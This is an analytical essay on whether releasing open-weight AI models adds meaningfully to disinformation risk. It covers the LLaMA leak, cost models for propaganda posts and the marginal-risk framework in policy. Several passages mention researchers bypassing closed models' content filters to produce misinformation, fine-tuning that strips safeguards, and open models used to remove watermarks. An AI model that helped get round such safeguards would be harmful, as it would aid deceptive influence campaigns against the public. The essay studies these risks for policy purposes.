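# The marginal-risk argument against restricting open AI models over disinformation

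## 2019 to mid-2023: the claim that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Since 2019, researchers, companies and legislators have disagreed about whether developers should withhold weights because propagandists might use them to produce disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Some favour access controls, such as withholding weights, vetting users or closing accounts, because they fear that a freely available text generator will strengthen influence operations, the organised and usually covert campaigns to shift opinion in a target population. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply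 that propagandists have always had enough text.

Narayanan is a professor who works on algorithmic fairness and privacy. Kapoor was his doctoral student and, according to VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI snake oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*, a former software engineer at Facebook. They became known for AI Snake Oil, a newsletter that criticizes exaggerated claims about AI.

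The dispute is over how much risk the release of open models adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues, calls this marginal risk, defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. The 2023 essays make the same kind of comparison without using the term.

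Releasing a model's weights reduces the developer's control over it. The developer can stop handing out new copies but cannot recall the old ones, which users can share on peer-to-peer networks. By default, it cannot see what people do with the model, because they run it on their own machines or rented ones. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples they choose. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can restrict or block a user, at least "in theory", as Kapoor and colleagues put it. They also point out that fine-tuning weakens the safeguards of closed models too, where the developer allows it. Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about how useful the lost control was against disinformation.

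### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The worry about open models and disinformation goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI wrote that new technologies were making it cheaper to generate fake content and to wage disinformation campaigns, as if the two costs fell together. Narayanan and Kapoor would later distinguish the cost of generating content from the cost of waging a campaign.

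OpenAI then released the model in stages. It published the smallest version (124 million parameters) immediately, one of roughly 350 million in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. In its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits. It said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change the release plan.

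OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is fairly weak evidence of safety. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, so propagandists could have used the model, though OpenAI knew of none that had.

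*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking study, divided effective disinformation into convincing content and the network behaviour that spreads it. Its tests covered only the content, by having models write social media posts.

### The LLaMA leak and the March essay

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Within days someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called it the most powerful language model then available to the public and said its use for disinformation was "eminently possible". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that this was the worst outcome, because any malicious actor who looked for LLaMA could get it while it remained fairly closed to the general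 public.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) published *The LLaMA is out of the bag* within days of the leak. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented case apart from a research study. They doubted that cases were simply going unreported, because other kinds of misuse kept coming to light: students cheated on homework, bot-written submissions overran a science fiction magazine, and CNET published investment advice full of errors. The people responsible were trying to save time or make money rather than hurt anyone. They also did not need open weights, since a chatbot trained to refuse requests for misinformation can still be asked to write a student's essay.

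They credited their explanation to Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, who had suggested that the cost of producing lies is not the limiting factor in influence operations. They compared this to spam, citing a paper in which Cormac Herley argued that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. Jenna Burrell, drawing on years of field research, objected that Herley's theory did not fit how people in Nigeria use the internet, and the authors added a note accepting that readers should not rely on the theory. The claim about disinformation does not depend on the spam comparison, but without it the March essay offers little support for the claim beyond the absence of known cases.

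The authors acknowledged that they could be wrong and proposed a test. They said that if reports of malicious use stayed conspicuously absent over the next few months, now that LLaMA had leaked, everyone should rethink the risk. A low risk of malicious use would be an argument for releasing weights, but they had no opinion on whether developers should release them, since misuse was only one factor in a complex question. They warned readers to be wary of companies that use "evidence-free claims of misuse" to argue for keeping models proprietary, because those companies have a commercial interest in the conclusion. In an update about malware, they said it would count against openness if malware written with language models turned up in real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this misuse than ChatGPT already did, which is in effect a marginal-risk test.

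Matt Salganik, a colleague, sent them an objection to the proposed test. Wildlife biologists adjust their counts because some species are harder to spot than others. He suggested that the known cases of misuse might likewise be just the ones that were easy to catch, and that others might never be discovered. In their published reply, they called this possible in theory but implausible. Classifiers do poorly at identifying single passages of machine-written text, but estimating how much of it a large collection contains is much easier, and a propagandist who worked to evade the classifiers might find it easier to write by hand.

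This reply seems to me only partly successful.

A detector that misses most machine-written posts can still reveal a large increase in them if its error rates stay constant, but it will not identify a campaign of a few hundred accounts among millions of ordinary users who also write with chatbots. Someone also has to run the detector on the platforms' data and publish the results, and the March essay called on platforms to start doing this. By June the same authors described such classifiers as inaccurate and noted that OpenAI's own missed about three-quarters of machine-written text.

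Salganik also asked why researchers could not just use models through a company's interface, which the company can monitor and shut off. The authors answered that studying some scientific questions, such as whether language models build internal models of the world, requires access to the weights.

### June 2023: cheaper lies or new capabilities

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak, in a letter that Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They complained that LLaMA would always be available to bad actors, whereas the developer of a centralised model could update it in response to abuse. They acknowledged that openness helps research and competition. The first misuses they listed were spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. The argument that disinformation is hard to spread does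 not address most of these.

Four days later, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor opposed a proposal to let only licensed companies build state-of-the-art models. They argued that non-proliferation benefits only the incumbents. This is firmer than anything they had said in March, though it concerns licences to build models rather than rules about publishing weights.

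Their fuller treatment of disinformation, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, appeared the same month at the Knight First Amendment Institute. It covers generative AI as a whole, both open and closed. For each malicious use, they ask whether AI gives bad actors a new capability or only makes an old one cheaper, and they place disinformation in the second group. People skilled in Photoshop could already make almost anything look real, but AI makes fake text, images and video much cheaper to produce. They allow that it may also help propagandists sound more fluent in a foreign culture. But they argue that getting a falsehood into people's feeds still costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI does not lower that cost. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, their short summary of the essay, they write that the bottleneck "has always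 been distributing disinformation, not generating it".

Their example was only weeks old. On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500 briefly fell about 0.3%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). According to Hurst (2023), in *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter*, several accounts with blue "verified" ticks posted it, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed, and so did RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which had more than 3 million followers there. Twitter had recently begun selling the ticks without requiring proof of identity. One post by a cryptocurrency account drew over 500,000 views. The local fire department denied that anything had happened.

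Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the image was poor, with fence bars that merged into one another. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well, and a hoaxer trying to move the stock market could have paid an artist for ten minutes' work. They attribute the hoax's spread to cheap access to verified accounts. They are persuasive on this case, but it fits poorly with the general claim that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, because here a platform had made spreading it easy by selling verification. The difficulty of distribution depends on what platforms do, and when distribution gets easier, producing the content becomes a larger share of the total effort.

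The authors also argue that people overestimate how much disinformation on social media affects those who see it. They cite Eady and colleagues, who studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election and detected no meaningful effect on attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The Knight essay reaches a different conclusion about two other uses. Non-consensual intimate imagery harms its victim even if few people see it, and people can now use AI on a personal laptop to make fake videos that were once prohibitively expensive. Voice cloning is also a new capability, since a tool can now copy a voice from a minute of recording. One employee wired 220,000 euros to a foreign account because he thought his boss had authorised it. A scammer needs to reach only one person, so the difficulty of mass distribution offers no protection. The essay is therefore not a general defence of generative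 AI, and its reasoning about disinformation does not apply to these harms.

If distribution is the hard part, defences should focus on it. The authors want platforms and fact-checkers to share digital fingerprints of known deceptive media, so that once one platform identifies a fake, others can recognise it. They have little faith in marking or detecting AI content. Provenance standards are voluntary, so bad actors will ignore them. Watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a model's output, work well until someone uses an open model and switches the watermark off, or has LLaMA rephrase the marked text of a stronger model. That last point counts against openness, because released weights help to defeat a defence that closed developers could otherwise offer. The authors can dismiss this objection only because they think watermarking addresses a non-problem. They acknowledge that their approach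 may impose costs on platforms, journalists and fact-checkers, and suggest making AI companies pay a share.

### The exception and the argument in steps

In March, Narayanan and Kapoor had made an exception for personalised conversation, which, as two papers on their reading list stressed, can persuade far better than a single untargeted message. They wrote that this ability, rather than cheaper messages, is "probably the biggest threat" from language models for both disinformation and fraud. The Pentagon case doesn't apply here, because a hoaxer can use an old photograph instead of a fake image, but the only older substitute for thousands of tailored conversations is thousands of hours of paid human labour. The June discussion of disinformation omits this point, and a reader of the summary post objected that one-to-one personalisation was a step change, not just a saving.

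The authors never set their argument out in steps. Put together from the two essays and applied to open weights, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A disinformation campaign needs both generation (producing the content) and distribution (getting it in front of people). This is close to true by definition.
2. Generation was already cheap compared with distribution before language models arrived. This is empirical.
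3. Generative AI makes generation cheaper still and leaves the cost of distribution about where it was. This is empirical, and could change as the technology does.
4. When distribution is the bottleneck, cheaper or better content adds little to the harm a campaign does. This is empirical as well, though the authors treat it almost as a matter of logic.
5. What open weights offer a propagandist, beyond closed models and older tools, is mainly help with generation. This is empirical.
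6. Therefore releasing weights adds little to the risk from disinformation, and that risk is a weak reason to restrict them.

Premises 2 and 3 limit the savings. Suppose a campaign spends a share *s* of its budget on generation and the rest on distribution. A model that made generation free would cut the total cost by *s*, so the same money would pay for at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as many campaigns of the same kind. That is about 11% more campaigns if *s* is 10%, and twice as many if *s* is 50%. Neither essay gives a figure for *s*. The June essay cites the March one for the claim that generation is not the bottleneck, and the March essay bases that claim on Lazar's suggestion.

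Premise 4 looks the most open to challenge. It assumes that producing content and getting it seen are separate tasks, and on some platforms they are not. Elsewhere, the Knight essay notes that on services like TikTok, where an algorithm chooses what people see, the content matters rather than who made it, and that some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views. On such a platform, a propagandist can gain distribution by cheaply generating many variants and keeping the ones that catch on.

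The authors had some support for premise 5. They cited work by Daniel Kang and others, who got around the content filters of models behind a company's interface and had them generate misinformation, so the closed models used as a baseline were not obviously safe either. But getting around filters takes effort, and a company may notice and close the account. In 2023, Micah Musser set out to estimate how much these obstacles cost a propagandist and how much open weights would save.

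## 2023: the case for access controls and what they would cost a propagandist

Musser worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and had already helped write a longer report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023), with researchers there, at OpenAI and at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues see the costs of a campaign differently from Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that social media had already made it cheaper to reach the public, but that most campaigns still needed many fake personas, automation or a steady stream of content.

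### What language models might change

Goldstein and colleagues sort the likely effects by actors, behaviour and content, a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François. Cheaper text could bring in actors who could not previously afford a campaign, and firms that sell propaganda could gain an advantage by automating. Operators could change their behaviour by running larger campaigns, testing more messages on one platform before spreading them on others, and talking with individual targets in real time. Propagandists who know little of a target's language or culture could produce more convincing content, and operators could word every post differently.

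The varied wording of AI-generated posts weakens the claim that generative AI leaves the cost of distribution roughly unchanged. Investigators have often caught fake networks because the accounts posted identical text. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, was exposed after an editor who had received an article from one of its invented journalists noticed that they plagiarised one another. Propagandists reach people through these accounts, and one who loses fewer of them spends less on replacements, so a tool that only writes text may still make distribution cheaper. Goldstein and colleagues do not estimate by how much, and they expect platforms to respond by looking for other signals.

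Their evidence that models were good enough comes from demonstrations. One researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from 4chan and then posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there. A medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. In a field experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, and the legislators answered both kinds at similar rates. In all three cases, though, anyone could use the channel, and doing so was practically free. The demonstrations are weak evidence about campaigns that must build an audience on social media, but they suggest that distribution is no obstacle where officials have invited the public to write to them.

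### Controlling access to models

A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the output and an audience that believes it. Goldstein and colleagues look for ways to interfere with each of these needs. To control access, companies could ask customers what they intend to do with a model, admit only trusted institutions, limit how much each user generates or refuse some requests. Developers could also protect their weights from theft and agree on norms for release, such as publishing in stages or reviewing the risks first.

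The report does not endorse any of these measures. It describes usage restrictions as a collective-action problem, because they work best if every company adopts them and each company has a commercial reason not to. They also depend on no public model being as effective and easy to use as the restricted ones. New norms could limit access to future models but would probably not keep propagandists from using the models already public, which by then included GPT-NeoX and BLOOM.

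In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) focus more on future models. They argue that some highly capable models likely to appear soon will be too risky to release openly, at least initially. They worry most about biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but add that highly persuasive, personalised disinformation at scale could also be an extreme risk. Because users can fine-tune released weights, safety tests before release reveal only part of what people could later do with the model.

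Openness usually helps defenders of ordinary software, because volunteers find flaws and patches are easy to distribute. Seger and colleagues doubt that the same is true of AI. They borrow considerations from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, including whether attackers would have obtained the capability anyway, whether good fixes exist and how hard those fixes are to distribute. They tentatively conclude that releasing AI models favours attackers more than releasing software does.

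Whether attackers would have had the capability anyway is essentially the marginal-risk question, and for disinformation the answer tends to favour openness, since propagandists could already write. The lack of good fixes favours restriction, because developers cannot patch people's susceptibility to disinformation as they would a software flaw. Seger and colleagues do not apply the list to disinformation specifically. Their most relevant example is CounterCloud, an experimental system that picked out political articles, wrote and published rebuttals, and tried to draw readers to them with tweets and invented journalists. They give no audience figures for it. They also say in a footnote that they do not claim existing models are already too risky, so their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023 was mostly about later models rather than LLaMA.

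Seger and colleagues propose several alternatives to open release. A developer could release a model in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but through a monitored service. It could let vetted recipients download the weights and record who they are, or build a research interface that gives trusted outsiders deeper access, including fine-tuning. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point that some science requires the weights. But they accept that research into a model's internal workings needs full or nearly full access, and that suitable research interfaces were not yet fully developed. Vetted downloads can also leak, as LLaMA's weights did after Meta distributed them this way.

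### Musser's cost model

To estimate how much money is at stake, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the cost of writing short social media posts by hand, with a closed model, or with an open one. He cited Narayanan and Kapoor's March essay among the sceptical views that prompted the question.

If a propagandist pays writers an hourly wage *w* and each writes *L* posts an hour, a post costs *w*/*L*. Musser took his figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, which suggest wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post then costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44.

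A model could in principle write everything unsupervised for at most a few cents a post. Musser thought most propagandists would still want someone to check the output, which changes the sum. Let *a* be how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, *IC* the cost of running the model once, and *p* the share of outputs that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. Reviewing one output costs *w*/(*aL*) in wages, and on average the reviewer must go through 1/*p* outputs to find a usable one. So each usable post costs

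(*w*/(*aL*) + *IC*) / *p*

In this example, writing a post by hand costs $0.44 (*w*/*L*), and a person can review outputs five times as fast as they can write posts (*a* = 5). Running the model costs $0.01 per output (*IC*), and half of the outputs are usable (*p* = 0.5). Each output then costs $0.098 to generate and review, or about $0.20 per usable post, which is roughly 55% less than writing by hand. The saving disappears if *p* falls to about 0.22 and grows to about 70% if *p* rises to 0.75.

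Musser did not know the true values, so he drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. On average, a model became worth using once about 25% of its outputs were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. Most of that uncertainty comes from *a*, which he inferred from studies of programmers using AI because he had no such data on propagandists. With 75% of outputs usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

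Ten million posts is a lot, but Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and those linked to Turkey about 15 million. Some of the Saudi and Egyptian material was automated posts from the Quran, however, which a language model could not have made much cheaper to produce. On the other hand, the cost model includes only savings, not improvements in quality, so it probably understates the benefit to a propagandist with a poor command of the target's language.

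### Monitoring with and without an open alternative

Musser represented a company's monitoring of its closed model as a probability of detection for each output, multiplied by a penalty of half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. He thought this might overstate the penalty companies could impose.

If the only alternative is writing by hand, detection rates below about 0.1% per output have little effect on a propagandist's costs. Costs rise noticeably between 0.1% and 1%, and at some point between 1% and 10%, writing by hand becomes cheaper than using the model. For a model with 75% usable outputs, Musser estimated that full deterrence would require a detection rate of about 4%, with a range of 0.9% to 12%. His plain-language summary, CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, described a 10% rate as extremely hard to achieve in practice.

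An open model that is nearly as good changes the result, because the propagandist can switch to it. The table below extends the worked example to include an open model 90% as reliable as the closed one (*p* = 0.45 instead of 0.5), assuming no set-up costs.

| How the posts are written | Cost per post | Cost of ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Closed model, no monitoring | $0.20 | $2.0 million |
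| Closed model, 1% detection per output | $0.33 | $3.3 million |
| Open model, 90% as reliable | $0.22 | $2.2 million |

Even perfect monitoring cannot push the price above the $0.22 that the open model costs. It can therefore add only about $220,000 to the cost of ten million posts, compared with $2.4 million if the alternative were writing by hand. Musser's full simulation produces a similar result. If the open model is 90% as good and both models produce usable text more than half the time, ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000. Without an open model, it could add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million.

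Set-up costs matter mainly for small campaigns. In one of Musser's scenarios, spending $600 to fine-tune an open model pays off after roughly 130,000 posts, compared with using an equally good closed model that has a 0.1% detection rate. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million pays off only after about 410 million posts if the alternative is a fine-tuned open model with 85% usable outputs, so Musser concluded that even states had little economic reason to do it. This supports the case for access controls because it implies that propagandists depend largely on models that other people choose to release.

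Supporters of access controls can argue from these results that openness defeats monitoring. Goldstein and colleagues note that restrictions deny propagandists some savings only while the best closed models stay well ahead of the open ones. Opponents can reply that capable open models are already available, so restricting one more achieves little. Both arguments are right, but they start from different baselines. In the worked example, the first usable open model lowers the cost of a post from $0.44 to $0.22 for someone who would otherwise write by hand, while a later open model with 50% usable outputs saves only another two cents.

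For short posts, the opponents of restrictions seem to have had the stronger argument by August 2023, when Meta had already released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. But *p* measures how reliable a model is at a particular task. Musser warned that a model might write good tweets and still do badly at longer articles, and the same could be true of sustained personal conversation, which Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out in March. If no open model yet does a task well, the next release could make a large difference.

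The model also depends on propagandists looking for the cheapest option, an assumption Musser himself questioned. Analysts had predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, but deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years even though the technology existed. A propagandist caught using a closed model might lose interest, in which case monitoring would work better than the figures indicate. Some operations did later move to open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues assessed Musser's paper against their own framework in 2024.

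### Adding the cost of distribution

Musser acknowledges that his figures cover only generation. He adds that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had argued. He gives no figure for how a campaign's budget divides between accounts and content.

If a hypothetical campaign spends 10% of its budget on generation, a 70% saving on generation cuts its total costs by 7%. If it spends half its budget on generation, the same saving cuts the total by 35%.

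Even these percentages overstate what open weights add, because they compare using a model with writing by hand. In the worked example, switching from the closed model with 1% detection to the open one saves about 11 cents a post, or roughly a quarter of the original writing cost. That saving is less than 3% of the whole budget when writing makes up 10% of it, and about 13% when writing makes up half.

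Better text generators alone cannot change this very much. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that fully automating the production of influence content is within reach, even with small models. That would remove the reviewer, whose wages make up most of the cost in Musser's formula. But a propagandist cannot save more than the share of the budget that the operation spends on generating content.

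This calculation would no longer hold if AI also made distribution cheaper. If AI halved distribution costs and cut generation costs by 70%, the campaign that spends only 10% on generation would become 52% cheaper. In Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that the bigger risk might come from changes in how content spreads. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates such campaigns, describes agents with memory, tools and platform accounts that maintain stable identities while working towards a shared goal. Such agents would take over work that staff now do to maintain fake accounts.

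Real people can also lend their accounts to a campaign. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes volunteers who post centrally produced AI-written messages, each worded differently. The campaign avoids paying troll farm salaries, but recruiting volunteers still costs more than running fully automated bots.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. The researchers still thought that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies at the time, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to one, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

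## 2024 onward: the marginal-risk framework, its use in policy and the objections to it

In February 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and 23 co-authors turned the comparison in the 2023 essays into a general procedure. They based it on threat modelling, a computer-security method in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how, and against what defences. They came from 16 organisations, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. These three companies publish or host open models, so they had a stake in the conclusions, as do the closed-model companies whose motives Narayanan and Kapoor had questioned.

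### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues never apply the whole procedure to disinformation, but an analyst who did might proceed as follows.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who would attempt it and their resources. A state agency with paid staff and thousands of fake accounts may gain much less from a free text generator than one person with a laptop does.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. State-linked operations had already posted tweets by the million, so the analyst needs to know how much those tweets changed what people believed or did.
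3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms look for fake accounts that behave alike or act together, which can work whether a person or a model wrote the posts.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks what a campaign could do with open weights that it could not do otherwise. The baseline may be the world as it is or a more restricted release, such as a closed model, but the analyst must check how well the closed model's safeguards work.
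5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Platforms can adapt, and open models may help them build better disinformation detectors.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate may depend on distribution staying expensive, for example, or on models becoming no more persuasive.

The authors think this explains why earlier research was so contentious. Different studies covered different steps, so two researchers could agree that a model writes good propaganda and still disagree about the risk because only one had considered the platforms' defences.

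### How the paper scored earlier research

Kapoor and colleagues chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it addressed each step of the framework clearly, partly or not at all. They found every analysis incomplete except Thiel and colleagues' study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but that it cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk to society.

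"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" used Musser's cost model as its example for disinformation. The paper gave the model full marks for identifying the threat and for stating its assumptions about the actors, the relative costs of open and closed models, and the cost of evading monitoring. It gave partial credit on existing risk, because Musser described Chinese and Russian operations but did not assess their effect on society beyond the number of posts. It gave no credit on existing defences, because he mentioned what platforms and developers do without assessing whether it works. On ease of defence, the paper noted that he had calculated the cost of avoiding monitoring on closed models but had not considered what platforms could do, such as moderating by behaviour or improving the tests that screen out bots.

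The paper also gives him no credit for evidence of marginal risk, the step that matters most here. It accepts that he showed generation becoming cheaper, but objects that he did not examine the demand for such content, whether it works in the real world, or whether open models help propagandists get past existing defences. He also left out the costs of distribution, such as maintaining user profiles and avoiding moderation, which the paper calls "likely to overshadow the cost of content creation".

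The complaint about distribution is fair, and Musser had made much the same point about his own figures. The score still looks a little harsh, because he had compared open weights with a monitored closed model, one of the baselines the fourth step allows, and had estimated the difference in cost. He had no way to estimate harm from cost, but neither do Kapoor and colleagues, who give no figure for how much more distribution costs than creating content. The claim that distribution is the bottleneck was still plausible but unmeasured, as it had been in 2023.

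The paper concludes that existing research is insufficient to tell how much open models add to the risk of disinformation, so the added risk could be low or high.

They worked through all six steps for only two kinds of misuse. They found a low marginal risk for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for finding bugs, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and the provider of a closed model cannot easily tell an attacker asking about a bug from a programmer who wants to fix it. They found a considerable marginal risk for digitally altered intimate images, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and share it with others who have no technical skill. But they thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. They favoured action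 against the fine-tuned versions and against distribution of the images.

Propagandists had adequate tools before open models, and a provider will struggle to tell propaganda from ordinary political writing. But open models also let amateurs do what once took skill or staff, and defenders may gain less from them against disinformation than in software security.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also says that the framework cannot decide whether a developer should release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added benefits against the added risks, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Even a small increase in disinformation could justify a restriction that had no downsides, so the case against restrictions also needs an estimate of the benefits of release. The framework covers only known kinds of misuse, not "unknown unknowns". It can show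 that developers and platforms need to coordinate, but it does not make them do so.

### The framework in government and industry

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the US Commerce Department for a report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments in a public consultation. Many commenters, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, urged it to focus on marginal risk.

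NTIA defined marginal risk more strictly than the 2024 paper did. Under the definition in its *Background* chapter, a risk is marginal only if open weights increase it compared with closed models, large models increase it compared with smaller ones and other technology, and future releases increase it beyond what already published weights allow. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

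NTIA's chapter on disinformation, *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, calls assessments "mixed" on whether open models pose risks distinct from those of closed ones. The agency saw evidence that people were already using open models to create disinformation, and it quoted researchers who expected better, cheaper and larger campaigns. It also reported the opposing argument that the cost of creating content is not the bottleneck, citing Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight essay. The agency's key question was whether volume alone could overwhelm platforms' gatekeepers. It noted that some were sceptical and cited the 2024 paper, although that paper had not analysed disinformation in detail.

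NTIA was more worried about political deepfakes, but not entirely consistent. It wrote that the capacity to make them with open models "has introduced marginal risk to the integrity of democratic processes", but also that current open models might not make the problem substantially worse, because closed models could produce deepfakes too. Its first example, a January 2024 robocall in a fake Biden voice, was made with a proprietary model.

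In July 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* (NTIA, 2024) recommended against restricting the weights of currently available systems. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, choose indicators for specific risks and set thresholds for changing policy. The recommendation applies "at this time" and leaves open restricting certain classes of weights later.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which the UK government coordinated with experts from 30 countries, described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. But the same report found that scientists still disagreed about how dangerous AI-driven manipulation of the public was, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out.

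OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company delayed the release for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. AI Frontiers adds that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

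This kind of test suits some risks better than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tuned open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other models. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds more software flaws than other models do, but it has much more trouble measuring whether a propaganda campaign would reach more people.

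Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They propose matching the scrutiny of an open model to its marginal risk. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level standardised tests, and one well below it lighter checks. They set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones because most controls on use disappear once the weights are public.

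They also argue that open models make disinformation campaigns cheaper and extend their reach, because users can remove any labels that identify content as AI-generated. If they are right, openness would affect how disinformation spreads as well as how it is produced. But the argument holds only if platforms act on the labels and propagandists can't remove them from the output of closed models. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that labelling would do much against disinformation.

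### The moving baseline

Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model makes disinformation 5% more harmful than the previous one did, and that each developer dismisses the increase as negligible. After ten releases, the harm has grown by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though no model looked dangerous compared with the one before it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect for successive open-weight releases, as do Tse and colleagues. The effect is also relevant to Özcan and colleagues' criticism that the gpt-oss decision relied on a "moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

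Similar criticisms have come from people who study closed-model developers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but warns that companies might each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models as a baseline. They remark that an airline could hardly ask a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI promises in its framework to keep its protections stronger than those of the competitor it compares itself with, which limits the decline in safeguards but does not prevent it.

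David Scott Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, rejects the concept of marginal risk altogether. In *Marginal Risk is BS*, he argues that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps, without slowing the overall pace. He is writing about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but the same argument applies to disinformation.

The best reply is to measure risk against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which one they use. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth developer in the illustration would have to report a 63% increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations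 still have no common baseline.

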